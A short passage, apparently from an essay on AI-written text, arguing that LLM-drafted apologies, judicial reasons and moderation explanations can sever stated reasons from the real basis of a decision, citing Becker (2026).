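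The remaining objection is to AI as the author of particular kinds of text. A community such as Wikipedia may simply prefer human writing, but that preference gives other communities no reason to follow. The reader of an apology wants to know what the sender thinks, and checking the facts does not reveal this. The sender can fix this only by adopting the words as their own, and then the AI has done little more than suggest them.

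Becker (2026), in *Truth, text, and technology*, argues that the deeper danger of LLMs is that they disrupt the relationship that texts maintain between citizens and institutions, on which democracies under the rule of law depend. For example, if a judge decides a case on instinct and has an LLM write the reasons, every sentence may be legally correct, but the losing side has still not learned why it lost.

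The same thing can happen in moderation. If a classifier removes a post and an LLM then writes the explanation, the poster receives reasons that played no part in the decision, and an appeal based on those reasons may not address what caused the removal.
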